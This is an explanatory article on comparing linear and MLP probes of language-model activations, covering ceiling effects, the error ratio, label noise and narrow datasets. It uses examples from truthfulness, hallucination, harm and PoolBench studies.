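# Ceiling effects and easy datasets in comparisons of linear and nonlinear probes

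## What linear and nonlinear probes are, and what equal scores are taken to mean

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out whether that activity carries a particular piece of information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates the heyday of this work to 2016–2019, when researchers tested whether a network layer revealed syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length. Safety researchers now train probes on language models to detect false statements, harmful requests and deception.

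Researchers often train two probes on the same data: a linear one, which can only add up evidence from separate parts of the model's activity, and a nonlinear one, which can also respond to combinations of those parts. When the two score about the same (parity), many researchers conclude that the model stores the concept in a simple linear form. This conclusion matters because popular methods for steering a model along a single direction rely on concepts being stored that way. How well parity supports it depends a good deal on how hard the test was.

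### Activations, layers and labels

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for every token, called the activation. An activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token after each one.

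*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) describes a typical experiment. Each of its four datasets holds 400 items. Each item joins a prompt to an answer supplied by the benchmark, labeled 1 if the answer is truthful and 0 if it is a hallucination (a fluent but unsupported claim). Aiersilan ran every item through the model once and kept each layer's activation at the answer's last token. He kept the model frozen and trained the probe on 70% of each dataset, using 10% for validation and the remaining 20% (80 items) for testing.

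The held-out test set is essential because a good score on the training items is uninformative. With 280 training points in 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random.

### The two probes

The linear probe multiplies each coordinate of the activation by a weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

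p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w the list of weights, b a constant and σ the sigmoid function. Researchers usually fit w and b by logistic regression. The points where p equals 0.5 form a flat surface that cuts the space in two. The score depends only on how far the activation lies along w, which is why researchers speak of a "truth direction".

An MLP probe (for multilayer perceptron) puts at least one hidden layer in between:

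p = σ(w₂·ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂)

Each hidden unit computes its own weighted sum, and the ReLU function replaces negative values with zero. Each unit therefore produces a surface with one crease, and adding many of these surfaces lets the probe bend its boundary or close it around a region. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used 256 hidden units. They left out the final sigmoid because they were predicting quantities such as latitude rather than yes/no labels. For a single label and 4,096 coordinates, a probe of that size has about a million adjustable numbers, while the linear probe has 4,097.

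An MLP probe with two ReLU hidden units can reproduce any linear probe exactly. If one unit receives z = w·h + b and the other receives −z, the difference between their outputs is ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. But a linear probe cannot reproduce every MLP probe. For example, if the label is positive when exactly one of two features is present, a small MLP can separate the classes but a linear probe cannot.

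### Accuracy, F1 and AUROC

Suppose a test set has 50 false statements, which the probe should flag, and 50 true ones. The probe flags 40 of the false statements and, wrongly, 5 of the true ones. Its accuracy is the share of correct decisions, (40 + 45)/100 = 0.85. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (40 of the 45 flags were right) and recall (the probe flagged 40 of the 50 false statements), here 0.84. It ignores the true statements that the probe correctly left unflagged. Both measures depend on the cut-off above which the probe flags a statement.

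AUROC needs no cut-off. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) defines it as the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. The 50 false and 50 true statements make 2,500 pairs of one false and one true statement, and an AUROC of 0.95 means that the probe ranks 2,375 of them correctly. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Two probes that score equally on one measure can differ on another. On Aiersilan's synthetic dataset of simple facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, both probes reached an AUROC of 1.00 on Llama, but the linear probe's accuracy was 0.933 and the MLP's was 0.988. Because the linear probe ranked the examples so well, most of its errors must come from a badly placed cut-off, and shifting its flat boundary slightly would have avoided them.

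### The inference from parity

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. An MLP probe can draw every boundary that a linear probe can draw, and many others.
2. If the model stored the concept in a nonlinear form, the MLP probe would make use of its extra freedom and score higher.
3. The MLP probe does not score higher.
4. Therefore the model stores the concept linearly.

*The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) gives an early version of this argument. Linear probes scored only a little below MLP probes on linguistic tasks, which the paper took as a sign that most of the relevant variables were linear. Gurnee and Tegmark make the argument most plainly, calling representations in Llama-2 models linear "given that nonlinear probes do not perform better". They had the models read news headlines and the names of places, people and artworks, and trained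 probes to predict locations and dates. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, the MLP's largest advantage was 0.020 in R², the share of the variation in the target that the predictions account for.

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) states the argument as a decision rule, in which a high linear score suggests a linear encoding and a significant gap between the linear and nonlinear probes indicates a nonlinear one. Agarwal set a threshold for the gap, flagging a concept as nonlinear when the MLP's AUROC exceeds the linear probe's by 0.03 or more.

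Research on truthfulness follows the same pattern. Aiersilan found linear and nonlinear probes within 0.01 AUROC of each other in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and concluded that the truthfulness signal is approximately linear. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) found a difference of at most 0.002 in nine combinations and called the boundary "overwhelmingly linear". They limited this claim to paired examples, in which the dataset supplies both the correct and the hallucinated answer.

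Some papers don't use a nonlinear probe. Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, trained linear probes to tell positive from negative emotion and read the higher accuracy in larger models as "suggesting better generalization and a strong linear structure representing emotion". *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) describes this habit in earlier work, which treats linear separability as evidence for a direction and against a curved shape.

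The argument depends most on step 2, which is also the least secure step. It assumes that the test items include cases where a nonlinear encoding would make a difference, and that the MLP probe would learn to exploit it. Gurnee and Tegmark's results give some reason to doubt the second assumption. The MLP scored lower than the linear probe in nine of their 18 comparisons, with the largest gap for headline dates in the smallest model (0.467 against 0.564). An MLP can copy a linear probe exactly, so training must have failed to find a solution that was available, and it may well fail to find a nonlinear one too.

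### Three different claims

"The concept is linear" can mean any of these:

- A linear readout suffices on this data.
- The activations hold no further information about the concept that only a nonlinear probe could extract.
- The model's own encoding of the concept is linear.

The easiest claim to establish is that a linear readout suffices. A high held-out score supports it, with or without an MLP for comparison, and it may be all that matters to someone building a monitor. A linear probe adds one weighted sum to the model's existing computation and is harder to overfit than an MLP. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), a study of hallucination detection in mixed Hindi and English, reports that MLP probes rarely helped much and sometimes did far worse where examples of one class were scarce. It therefore recommends linear probes as the main method, a sound engineering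 conclusion that requires no theory of how the model encodes truth.

The qualifier "on this data" is necessary, though. In a small pilot, the mean-shift study by Lee and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.943 on paired examples. The direction from those examples scored 0.477, no better than chance, on answers that the model had written itself. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives an even sharper example. It fits probes in settings where the true answer is always also the answer the task calls for. Two of its probes were perfect on held-out examples of that kind, but when both were tested on one set of trials where the two answers differed, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

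Equal scores are evidence about whether further nonlinear information exists, because the MLP could have used such information and scored no higher. But that evidence covers only these examples, this probe and this amount of training. Lee, Seo and Lim also removed the direction that joins the average factual activation to the average hallucinated one, and detection fell to 0.499. Once two classes share the same average, a logistic regression has nothing to distinguish them by, however different their shapes, so the score would have been near chance whether or not a nonlinear signal remained. For some concepts, a nonlinear probe does find more. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2021 that recovered the syntactic structure of sentences more accurately with a nonlinear probe than with comparable linear ones, in several languages.

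The claim about the model's own encoding concerns representational form, the geometric shape in which the model holds the concept. This is usually the claim that interests people, but probe scores support it least directly. Gurnee and Tegmark hedged it with "or at the very least are linearly decodable" and explained how their result could mislead. Suppose a model has no notion of longitude, only a separate feature for each country. A linear probe could weight each country's feature by that country's longitude and place every city roughly right. The probe would then have learned the map from the labels rather than from the model. To check for this, they withheld whole countries from training. For the largest model, the average error on the withheld places rose from 0.071 to 0.164, on a scale where random guessing gives 0.5. So the probes had picked up something more general than a list of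 countries, though Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence and did not rule out a hierarchy of such features.

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) reports a simulation in which two hidden quantities were passed through a set of fixed random waves and then through an untrained network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly. The same was true of a trained network, so the usual score did not distinguish the two. Predicting the activations from the quantities did distinguish them. In networks 1,024 units wide, the quantities accounted for 99% of the variation in the activations of a network trained with a penalty on large weights, and about 20% in the random network.

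Their standard for a linear representation is strict, since the concept has to dominate the activations. Many researchers mean something weaker by a truth direction. The direction in the mean-shift study, for example, carried less than 3% of the variance. Two smooth quantities are also easy targets for a probe. Still, given the simulation, we can't presume that a near-perfect linear score requires the network to be organised around the concept.

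Research on how language models represent numbers shows how one of these claims can be true without another. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, found no clear advantage for MLP probes and took this as proof that number values can be represented linearly, or nearly so. Yet at every layer, their linear probes came within 1% of the right number less than half the time. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists a later finding that other models represent the numbers in two-digit addition as a spiral. These results are compatible because, if a spiral climbs steadily along an axis, a linear probe can recover a number's position along that axis without detecting the turns around it.

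The same survey proposes that any claim of linearity should name the model, layer, concept and dataset. It also separates whether a representation has formed from whether the model uses it. Probe scores are evidence only of whether it has formed. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to alter the activation and watch the output change. Marks and Tegmark (2023) did this for simple true/false statements in *The Geometry of Truth*.

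### Ceiling effects and headroom

If a strong student who has just finished school and a university mathematics teacher both score 20 out of 20 on an easy arithmetic exam, their equal marks don't show that they know the same amount of mathematics, because the exam had no question that only one of them could answer. This is a ceiling effect, which occurs when scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer reflect real differences.

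Headroom is the difference between the linear probe's score and the best score attainable on the dataset. Wrong labels and ambiguous items may keep the best attainable score below 1, so the headroom is at most 1 minus the linear probe's score.

In six of Aiersilan's 12 combinations, the linear probe's AUROC was already 0.997 or higher, so no MLP could have beaten it by more than 0.003. A gain of no more than 0.01 was therefore guaranteed. The comparisons on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with plausible wrong answers, are more informative because the linear probe scored between 0.904 and 0.915, which left room for improvement. The MLP gained between 0 and 0.010 there. Gurnee and Tegmark's linear R² values, between 0.219 and 0.911, are even further from the ceiling, so saturation does not explain the parity they found, whether or not their inference from it is sound.

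In PoolBench, six concepts, including academic tone and bureaucratic language, had a linear AUROC above 0.90 with every method of summarising a passage's activations. None of these six failed Agarwal's linearity check. Another six, including toxicity and sentiment, had average scores between 0.70 and 0.90, the range where Agarwal sees "genuine headroom", and four of those failed the check on both Llama and Gemma. A ceiling would produce this pattern by hiding gaps between probes on the easy concepts, but the pattern would also appear if those concepts were easy because the model stores them linearly. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

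## How scores near the maximum hide a difference

A nonlinear probe can only improve on a linear one by fixing its mistakes. For accuracy, a mistake is a wrongly classified item, and for AUROC it is a pair of examples in the wrong order. Writing s for either score:

s(MLP) − s(linear) ≤ 1 − s(linear)

This holds for any model, concept and pair of probes, because no score exceeds 1.

### The error ratio

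A fairer measure than the raw gap is the share of the linear probe's errors that remain when the MLP takes over:

error ratio = (1 − s(MLP)) / (1 − s(linear))

The ratio is 1 when the probes make equally many errors, 0.5 when the MLP makes half as many, and above 1 when it makes more. Suppose an MLP always makes a fifth fewer errors than the linear probe, for a ratio of 0.8. The gap between their scores is then 0.06 where the linear probe scores 0.70, 0.02 where it scores 0.90, and 0.002 where it scores 0.99. A fixed cut-off on the gap, such as the 0.03 that Agarwal used, would label only the first concept nonlinear, even though the MLP makes a fifth fewer errors on all three.

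The ratio is unstable when there are few errors. On a test set of 80 items, a linear accuracy of 0.975 means two errors, so one item classified correctly by luck can move the ratio from 1 to 0.5. If the linear probe makes no errors, the ratio is undefined. The ratio is also affected by faults in the underlying score. On Aiersilan's simple facts, it is only 0.18, but the linear probe lost accuracy there mainly because of a misplaced cut-off. Papers should therefore print the error counts next to the ratio.

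### The same improvement at different heights

AUROC also compresses differences gradually, well before it reaches 1. In a simple model of this effect, the probe's scores for negative and positive examples follow two bell curves of the same width, with the positive curve further to the right. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime").

Now draw one positive and one negative example at random and subtract the negative's score from the positive's. The difference also follows a bell curve, centred on d′. Its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of the two scores add up. The probe ranks the pair correctly whenever the difference is above zero, so:

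AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

Here Φ is the normal cumulative function, which gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The table shows the effect of a better probe that widens the separation by a quarter, from four starting points. The last column gives the share of positives the probe catches when its cut-off wrongly flags 1% of negatives.

| Separation d′ | AUROC | Gap | Error ratio | Caught at 1% false positives |
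|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1.25 | 0.760 → 0.812 | 0.051 | 0.79 | 9% → 14% |
| 2 → 2.5 | 0.921 → 0.961 | 0.040 | 0.49 | 37% → 57% |
| 3 → 3.75 | 0.983 → 0.996 | 0.013 | 0.24 | 75% → 92% |
| 4 → 5 | 0.9977 → 0.9998 | 0.002 | 0.09 | 95.3% → 99.6% |

The proportional improvement is the same in every row, but the gap between the probes is about 24 times smaller in the last row than in the first. Rounded to two decimals, both probes' scores in the last row would be 1.00. In this model, a widening of a quarter produces a gap above a threshold of 0.03 only if the linear probe's AUROC is between roughly 0.63 and 0.95.

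The error ratio, by contrast, exaggerates differences near the ceiling, where a modest sharpening of the scores removes nine ranking errors in ten. So the ratio corrects for the bound on the gap, but it can't put easy and hard datasets on a common scale. Real scores seldom follow two equal bell curves, so these figures are best taken as an illustration of how strong the compression can be.

### Wrong labels lower the ceiling

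The maximum score is often below 1. If 2% of the test labels are wrong, a probe that classifies every item correctly will score 0.98. A linear probe that scores 0.98 on such a dataset has no headroom, although the bound above gives 0.02.

If the wrong labels are random and equally common in both classes, accuracy and AUROC follow the same formula, where η is the share of wrong labels:

measured score = η + (1 − 2η) × true score

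If a linear probe has a true accuracy of 0.99 and an MLP has a true accuracy of 1.00, then with 2% wrong labels their measured accuracies are 0.970 and 0.980. The apparent error ratio is 0.68, so the MLP seems to remove about a third of the linear probe's errors when it actually removes all of them. Researchers can correct for this by replacing the 1 in both formulas with an estimate of the ceiling, which they can get by having people recheck a sample of the labels.

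Unlike random labelling mistakes, mistakes that follow a pattern are something a probe can learn. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. GPT-4o labelled both the training data and the test data, and they acknowledge that the probes may simply have learned which conversations GPT-4o labels as high-stakes. Any consistent mistakes in its labels would not lower the maximum score, and the probe that reproduced them best would score higher. An MLP can reproduce a wider range of such mistakes than a linear probe can, so on labels like these even a real gap in the MLP's favour might reflect the labelling mistakes more than how the model represents the concept.

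McKenzie and colleagues reduced the noise by discarding items that GPT-4o marked as ambiguous or labelled with low confidence. They also checked subsets by hand and found high agreement. This filtering raises the ceiling, but it also removes borderline cases, where a curved boundary and a flat one are most likely to give different results.

### Measures that keep moving near the top

Two other measures can still separate probes when accuracy and AUROC have stopped doing so.

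The first is the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, shown in the last column of the table. It depends only on the part of the ranking where the highest-scoring negatives lie. In the bell-curve model, it rises fastest when the AUROC already looks close to its maximum. The share of positives caught rises by 20 percentage points as the AUROC goes from 0.92 to 0.96, for instance.

A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss many cases at a low false positive rate. McKenzie and colleagues tested the high-stakes probes, which read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, on six datasets unlike the synthetic training data. The average AUROC was above 0.91, but at a 1% false positive rate the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language model monitor caught 55%. The ranking of methods also depended on the measure. The probes had a higher AUROC than a prompted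 Llama-3.1-8B but caught fewer high-stakes cases than it did at a 1% false positive rate. The study did not compare linear probes with MLPs, but their ranking could reverse in the same way.

One serious weakness of the measure is that it depends on very few items, the highest-scoring negatives. The smallest of the six test sets has 86 items, of which 43 are low-stakes negatives. A single false alarm among those 43 is already a rate of 2.3%, so to stay within 1% the cut-off has to lie above all of them, and one odd conversation can decide the result. In the largest set, with 2,984 items, the same limit allows about 15 false alarms.

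The share of positives caught at a 1% false-positive rate is also extremely sensitive to wrong labels. Suppose again that 2% of the labels are wrong at random, and that a probe separates the true classes perfectly. Among the items labelled negative, 2% are really positive, and the probe rightly gives them high scores. To keep false positives at 1%, the cut-off has to rise until it excludes half of these mislabelled items. It then also excludes half of the correctly labelled positives, so the probe catches only 49% of the items labelled positive. It is therefore hard to tell how much room for improvement a figure such as 43% leaves unless the label error rate is known to well within one percentage point.

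The second measure, log loss, is the average of −ln(p) over the test items, where p is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label. If two probes classify every item correctly, but one gives the correct labels a probability of 0.90 and the other 0.99, both have an accuracy and AUROC of 1, but their log losses are 0.105 and 0.010. Log loss also uses every test item, so it depends less on a few extreme negatives.

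Probes can differ in confidence for reasons unrelated to how the model encodes the concept. When a flat boundary separates the training classes perfectly, logistic regression can keep lowering its training loss by scaling up all its weights, without moving the boundary. The penalty on large weights limits this, so the log loss partly depends on how strong a penalty the researcher chose. A single overconfident mistake can also dominate the log loss. If an MLP gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on 79 items and 0.001 on the eightieth, its log loss is no better than that of a probe that gives every correct label about 0.91.

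An MLP can have a lower log loss than a linear probe while using exactly the same direction, because it can convert positions along that direction into more accurate probabilities. To rule this out, researchers can fit a flexible one-dimensional curve from score to probability for each probe, on separate validation data, before comparing losses. This concern arises in practice. McKenzie and colleagues found that the probabilities from the high-stakes probes were imperfectly calibrated, meaning that they did not match the observed frequencies, and therefore identified uncertain cases by their distance from the median score instead of from 0.5.

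### Ceilings and floors in PoolBench

PoolBench is useful for studying these effects because it tests concepts ranging from easy to very hard under one protocol. Agarwal tested 17 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, with about 700 positive and 700 negative training passages for most concepts. For the linearity check, Agarwal averaged the activations over all tokens in each passage and compared logistic regression with a two-layer MLP. The threshold of 0.03 was 60% of the smallest effect the benchmark was designed to detect.

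The concepts fall into three separate groups when sorted by their linear AUROC on Llama, averaged in the same way. The last column is based on the list of flagged concepts in the paper's main text.

| Linear AUROC on Llama | Concepts | Flagged as nonlinear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.977 to 1.000 | academic tone, bureaucratic language, code documentation, depression, narrative, planning, numerical precision | 0 of 7 |
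| 0.874 to 0.905 | frustration, film-review sentiment, deference, toxicity | 4 of 4 |
| about 0.41 to 0.43 | causation, contrast, hedging, conditionality, legal formality, negation density | 2 of 6 |

None of the seven concepts in the top group could have failed, because their linear AUROCs were too high for the MLP to score 0.03 higher. Six had a linear AUROC above 0.999, so the MLP could gain less than 0.001. For the seventh, numerical precision, it could gain at most 0.023. In the middle group, where a gap of 0.03 was possible, every concept failed.

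This pattern is sharper than the one in Agarwal's own grouping, where four of six mid-range concepts failed. That grouping averages over models and over ways of summarising a passage. The two mid-range concepts that passed were numerical precision and conditionality. In the setting closest to the actual check on Llama, one of them is near the ceiling and the other is in the bottom group, so all 11 passes on Llama came from concepts where the probes were either nearly perfect or no better than guessing.

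In the middle group, where linear scores were between 0.874 and 0.905, the MLP must remove between a quarter and a third of the linear probe's ranking errors to reach the 0.03 gap that counts as a flag. If it removed a quarter of the errors for academic tone, where the linear probe scored 0.9998, the gap would be only 0.00005. The small gaps on the easy concepts therefore aren't evidence of linearity. Only four concepts had linear scores low enough for a difference to be visible, and the MLP did better on all four.

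Four concepts are not many, and the paper is inconsistent about which concepts it flagged on Mistral. The main text and appendix list the same six for Llama and Gemma: the four in the middle group, plus legal formality and negation density. For Mistral, the main text lists only five of these, because film-review sentiment narrowly passed with a gap of 0.027. The appendix instead describes Mistral as passing all six "and one extra", and names film-review sentiment as the extra, though it is already one of the six. A caption in the appendix also uses a threshold of 0.02, under which that sentiment result would be a failure. Most of the individual gaps appear only as bars in a chart, so readers cannot resolve these discrepancies from the printed numbers. The flags for toxicity, deference, frustration and sentiment on Llama and Gemma are consistent, but the Mistral results are too uncertain to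 use.

The main text also contains two claims about legal formality and negation density that can't both be true of the same model. It flags both concepts, which requires the MLP to lead the linear probe by at least 0.03. A few lines later, it includes them among five hard concepts on which the MLP did worse than the linear probe, by 0.008 to 0.18.

Even if the flags on these two concepts are right, they mean little because of a floor effect. When both probes score close to chance, their scores are no evidence about the shape of the concept, since the information may be missing from the activations or the MLP may have failed to learn it. A linear score near 0.5 is still informative if the MLP scores well.

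Agarwal attributes the results on the hardest cases to a limit of the model's representation at that layer, and points out that a reference method with access to more token-level information also stayed near chance. This interpretation calls for some caution because, for most of the hard concepts, the negative example is the positive passage with telltale words, such as causal connectives, removed or replaced. A search for those words would separate the classes almost perfectly. The text therefore contains the information needed to tell the classes apart, but that information is probably lost when the activations of 300 to 500 tokens are averaged into one.

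The scores are also somewhat too low for guessing, since with about 1,400 examples an AUROC of 0.41 is much further below 0.5 than sampling noise would normally put it. Splitting the pairs during cross-validation would produce this effect. With an original passage in the training set and its rewritten version in the test set, the probe would be trained on a near-copy of the test item with the opposite label. A more flexible probe would memorise more of these copies and do even worse, which would explain the large negative gaps. This explanation is a conjecture, but if it is right, the bottom group's scores reflect a flaw in the set-up and have no bearing on linearity.

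### Leaving saturated datasets out

The simplest response to a ceiling is to drop the dataset from the comparison. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) did this for image models in *SWORDBENCH*. Their benchmark includes artificial tasks, such as detecting added noise or blur, on which AUROC was about 1.0. They excluded these tasks when comparing linear and nonlinear probes.

In one test, the researchers printed the word "church" across pictures of goldfish, which made a classifier built on the SigLIP image model less accurate. Several methods found a linear direction that detected the watermark with an AUROC of 1.0. Removing that direction from the image's representation should have restored the classifier's accuracy, but the effect varied greatly between methods despite their identical scores. About 2% of the lost accuracy remained after removing the direction from one method, compared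 with about 49% for the direction from a linear support vector machine.

The linear-nonlinear comparison used the two remaining datasets with enough concepts, one of faces and one of skin lesions. The nonlinear probes were a support vector machine with a curved boundary and TabPFN, a transformer pretrained to classify rows of tabular data. On the image model DINOv2, the two best linear methods and both nonlinear ones each averaged 0.88 for faces and 0.91 for skin lesions. These ties are more informative than ties at 1.0, because the nonlinear probes could have scored up to 0.12 higher on faces and 0.09 higher on skin lesions.

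Zaigrajew and colleagues report no statistically significant difference between these linear methods and the nonlinear probes. But in their table of p-values, 3 of the 12 comparisons for faces across three image models fall below 0.05. Some differences were therefore consistent from one facial attribute to the next, though too small to change an average rounded to two decimals. For skin lesions, there were only four concepts, so the test they used could not have given a p-value below 0.125 even if one probe had scored higher on all four.

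## How a nonlinear encoding can look linear in a narrow dataset

When a linear probe is nearly perfect, an MLP cannot beat it by much. Linear probes often score this well, and one reason may be that some concepts really are encoded linearly. But a linear probe can also score perfectly on a nonlinear encoding if the dataset covers only part of that encoding, or if the activations contain enough other cues to the label.

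### Harm as a magnitude

Suppose a model encodes harm as distance from zero along one axis. Benign items lie at −1 and +1, and harmful items at −3 and +3. The sign encodes whether the text is a question (positive) or an instruction (negative).

If the dataset contains only questions, benign items are at +1 and harmful items are at +3. A linear probe with a cut-off at 2 and an MLP both reach 100% accuracy, even though the encoding is nonlinear.

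When the instructions are added, with all four groups in equal numbers, the best linear accuracy is 75%. A linear probe can make only one cut along the axis. A cut at 2 still classifies three groups correctly but misses the harmful instructions at −3, and no other cut does better. A quadratic probe, which receives z² as well as the position z, can reach 100% by flagging everything with z² above 4. A small MLP can do the same with two hidden units, ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z). Subtracting their outputs reproduces a linear probe, while adding them gives the magnitude |z|.

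A fitted logistic regression would score below 75%. Because both classes have the same average position, it would give every item a probability of 0.5.

Most real datasets would fall between these two cases. If a share q of each class, up to one half, lies on the negative side, the cut at 2 has an accuracy of 1 − q/2, and ranking items by position gives an AUROC of 1 − q.

| Share on the negative side | Best linear accuracy | AUROC of the same direction | Quadratic probe |
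|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 2% | 99% | 0.98 | 100% |
| 10% | 95% | 0.90 | 100% |
| 50% | 75% | 0.50 | 100% |

If 2% of items are on the negative side, a test set of 80 items would contain, on average, fewer than one item that the quadratic probe gets right and the linear probe gets wrong. So a few unusual examples are not enough to reveal the nonlinear encoding.

### Small pieces of curved surfaces

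The positive half of the magnitude code is exactly linear. Smoothly curved encodings are only approximately linear over a short range, but the approximation can be very good. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that recover concepts from activations, describes a nonlinear manifold as a shape that does not fit into a flat subspace but can look flat locally.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) applies this idea to the surface that a language model's activations trace as its estimate of a bell curve's mean changes. The researchers trained linear probes to distinguish nine means, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. Together, they covered the surface like flat tiles, and averaging the probe weights for neighbouring means gave a usable probe for the mean in between. A dataset with only two neighbouring means would need just one flat boundary, so it would contain hardly any evidence of the surface's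 overall shape.

How much can curvature cost a linear probe? *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) analyses two classes centred on different points of a sphere. The distance between the centres along the surface is an arc, but a linear probe can use only the chord, the straight line between them. For an arc of length r on a sphere of radius R:

chord = 2R · sin(r / 2R)

The chord of a 30-degree arc is 1% shorter than the arc, and the chord of a 180-degree arc is 36% shorter. Suppose the classes are 2 standard deviations apart along the arc. In the bell-curve model, a probe that could use the full length of the arc would have an AUROC of 0.921. A linear probe would reach 0.919 on the short arc and 0.816 on the long one. A nonlinear probe could therefore gain at most 0.002 in the narrow dataset and 0.105 in the wide one.

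These are upper limits, and the same paper explains that a nonlinear probe may be unable to reach them, depending on the noise. If each class is a single cloud with equal noise in every direction of the activation space, a flat boundary is already the best possible. So even on a wide dataset, equal performance by linear and nonlinear probes does not rule out a curved encoding.

In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, two hidden quantities ranged over a square. The researchers plotted the activations against the two decoded quantities and the direction of greatest remaining variance. The points from the trained network formed a flat plane, and those from the random network formed a saddle. The linear probe still succeeded on the saddle because it ignored the direction in which the surface bends.

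### Graded concepts sampled at their extremes

Harm, toxicity and confidence come in degrees, but many datasets contain only clear cases. Suppose a model places four levels of severity along an axis as follows:

- harmless: 0
- borderline but acceptable: 2
- harmful: 1
- extremely harmful: 3

The middle levels are out of order, perhaps because some acceptable questions about poisons sound more alarming than a politely worded harmful request. If the dataset contains only the harmless and extremely harmful items, any cut between 0 and 3 separates them perfectly. If it contains all four levels in equal numbers, the best single cut again gets 75%, while a nonlinear probe can reach 100% by making three cuts.

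If the levels are in the right order but unevenly spaced, a probe trained on yes/no labels will not reveal the curvature, even when the dataset covers the full range. If four levels sit at positions 0, 1, 4 and 9, a single threshold still separates the two acceptable levels from the two harmful ones. The spacing matters only when the probe has to predict the severity itself. If severities from 0 to 10 are encoded as their squares, the best linear prediction has an R² of 0.93, while a nonlinear one can reach 1. If the dataset contains only severities 0 and 10, both reach 1.

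Brain researchers face the same trade-off when they choose participants. In simulations by de Haas (2018, *How to Enhance the Power to Detect Brain–Behavior Correlations With Limited Resources*), scanning 30 people from the two extremes of a group of 180 gave about as good a chance of detecting a correlation as scanning 100 people chosen at random. *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* (Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar benefit in real scans, where choosing more people from both ends of the age range raised the standardised effect of age on grey matter volume by 60%, compared with a sample whose ages followed a bell curve.

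But de Haas acknowledges that extreme groups can conceal nonlinear relationships. He recommends covering the range as evenly as possible to distinguish a straight line from a curve, which made the correct choice more likely in his simulations. Similarly, a probe dataset of clear cases is poor for determining a signal's shape, though it is good for detecting whether the signal exists.

### An interaction with one factor held constant

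Adding "not" to a true statement such as "Paris is in France" makes it false, and adding it to a false one such as "Paris is in Spain" makes it true. A statement of this kind is therefore true when exactly one of two features is present: a match between city and country, or the word "not". This rule is called exclusive or (XOR).

If a model stored only these two features, each along its own axis, the four kinds of statement would form the corners of a square, with the true ones at two opposite corners. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four corners correctly, so its best accuracy is 75% when the four kinds are equally common. A probe that also receives the product of the two features can reach 100%.

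In a dataset without negations, however, a statement is true exactly when the city and country match, so the linear probe classifies every statement correctly. It also does so if every statement contains "not", although its weight on the match then has the opposite sign. On either dataset, the linear and nonlinear probes would score equally, so the comparison could not show that truth depends on an interaction between the match and negation.

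In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) found a similar reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. He wrote each fact in four forms: true and false, with and without negation. He computed a truth direction from the affirmative statements by subtracting the average activation of the false ones from that of the true ones. The direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but only 0.079 on negated ones, where it usually scored false statements higher than true ones.

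Still, a linear probe was enough for the full dataset. Vicidomini computed a second truth direction from the negated statements and added it to the first. The combined direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on negated statements. This worked because the two directions were about 115 degrees apart, and a direction halfway between them points partly along both. If the model had stored only the two features of the square, the directions would have been exactly opposite and their sum would have been zero. The second factor was therefore not visible in the affirmative dataset, but a linear probe could handle it once the data included negated statements.

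### When a linear probe can read an XOR

The square is also too simple because language models often store combinations of features in a form that a linear probe can read. One test gave Llama-2-13B statements about cities, each starting with "Alice:" or "Bob:", with and without "not". A linear probe could detect almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, although the model has no obvious use for this combination. On a copy of the model with shuffled weights, the probe did not beat the 75% accuracy that the two separate features guarantee. The extra information therefore seems to depend on what the model learned in training, not merely on its large number of dimensions.

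Nobody has fully explained this result. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a mechanism that might contribute. Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has neurons, by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. The paper constructs a single layer that computes "a and b" for every pair of features, with far fewer neurons than there are pairs. With a and b equal to 0 or 1, an XOR is then just a weighted sum:

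a XOR b = a + b − 2 · (a AND b)

A label that depends on an interaction between properties of the text, such as their XOR, can still be encoded linearly in the activations. A linear probe may then do well even on a dataset that includes every combination of the two properties, and similar accuracy from the linear and nonlinear probes would correctly indicate that the XOR is linearly readable.

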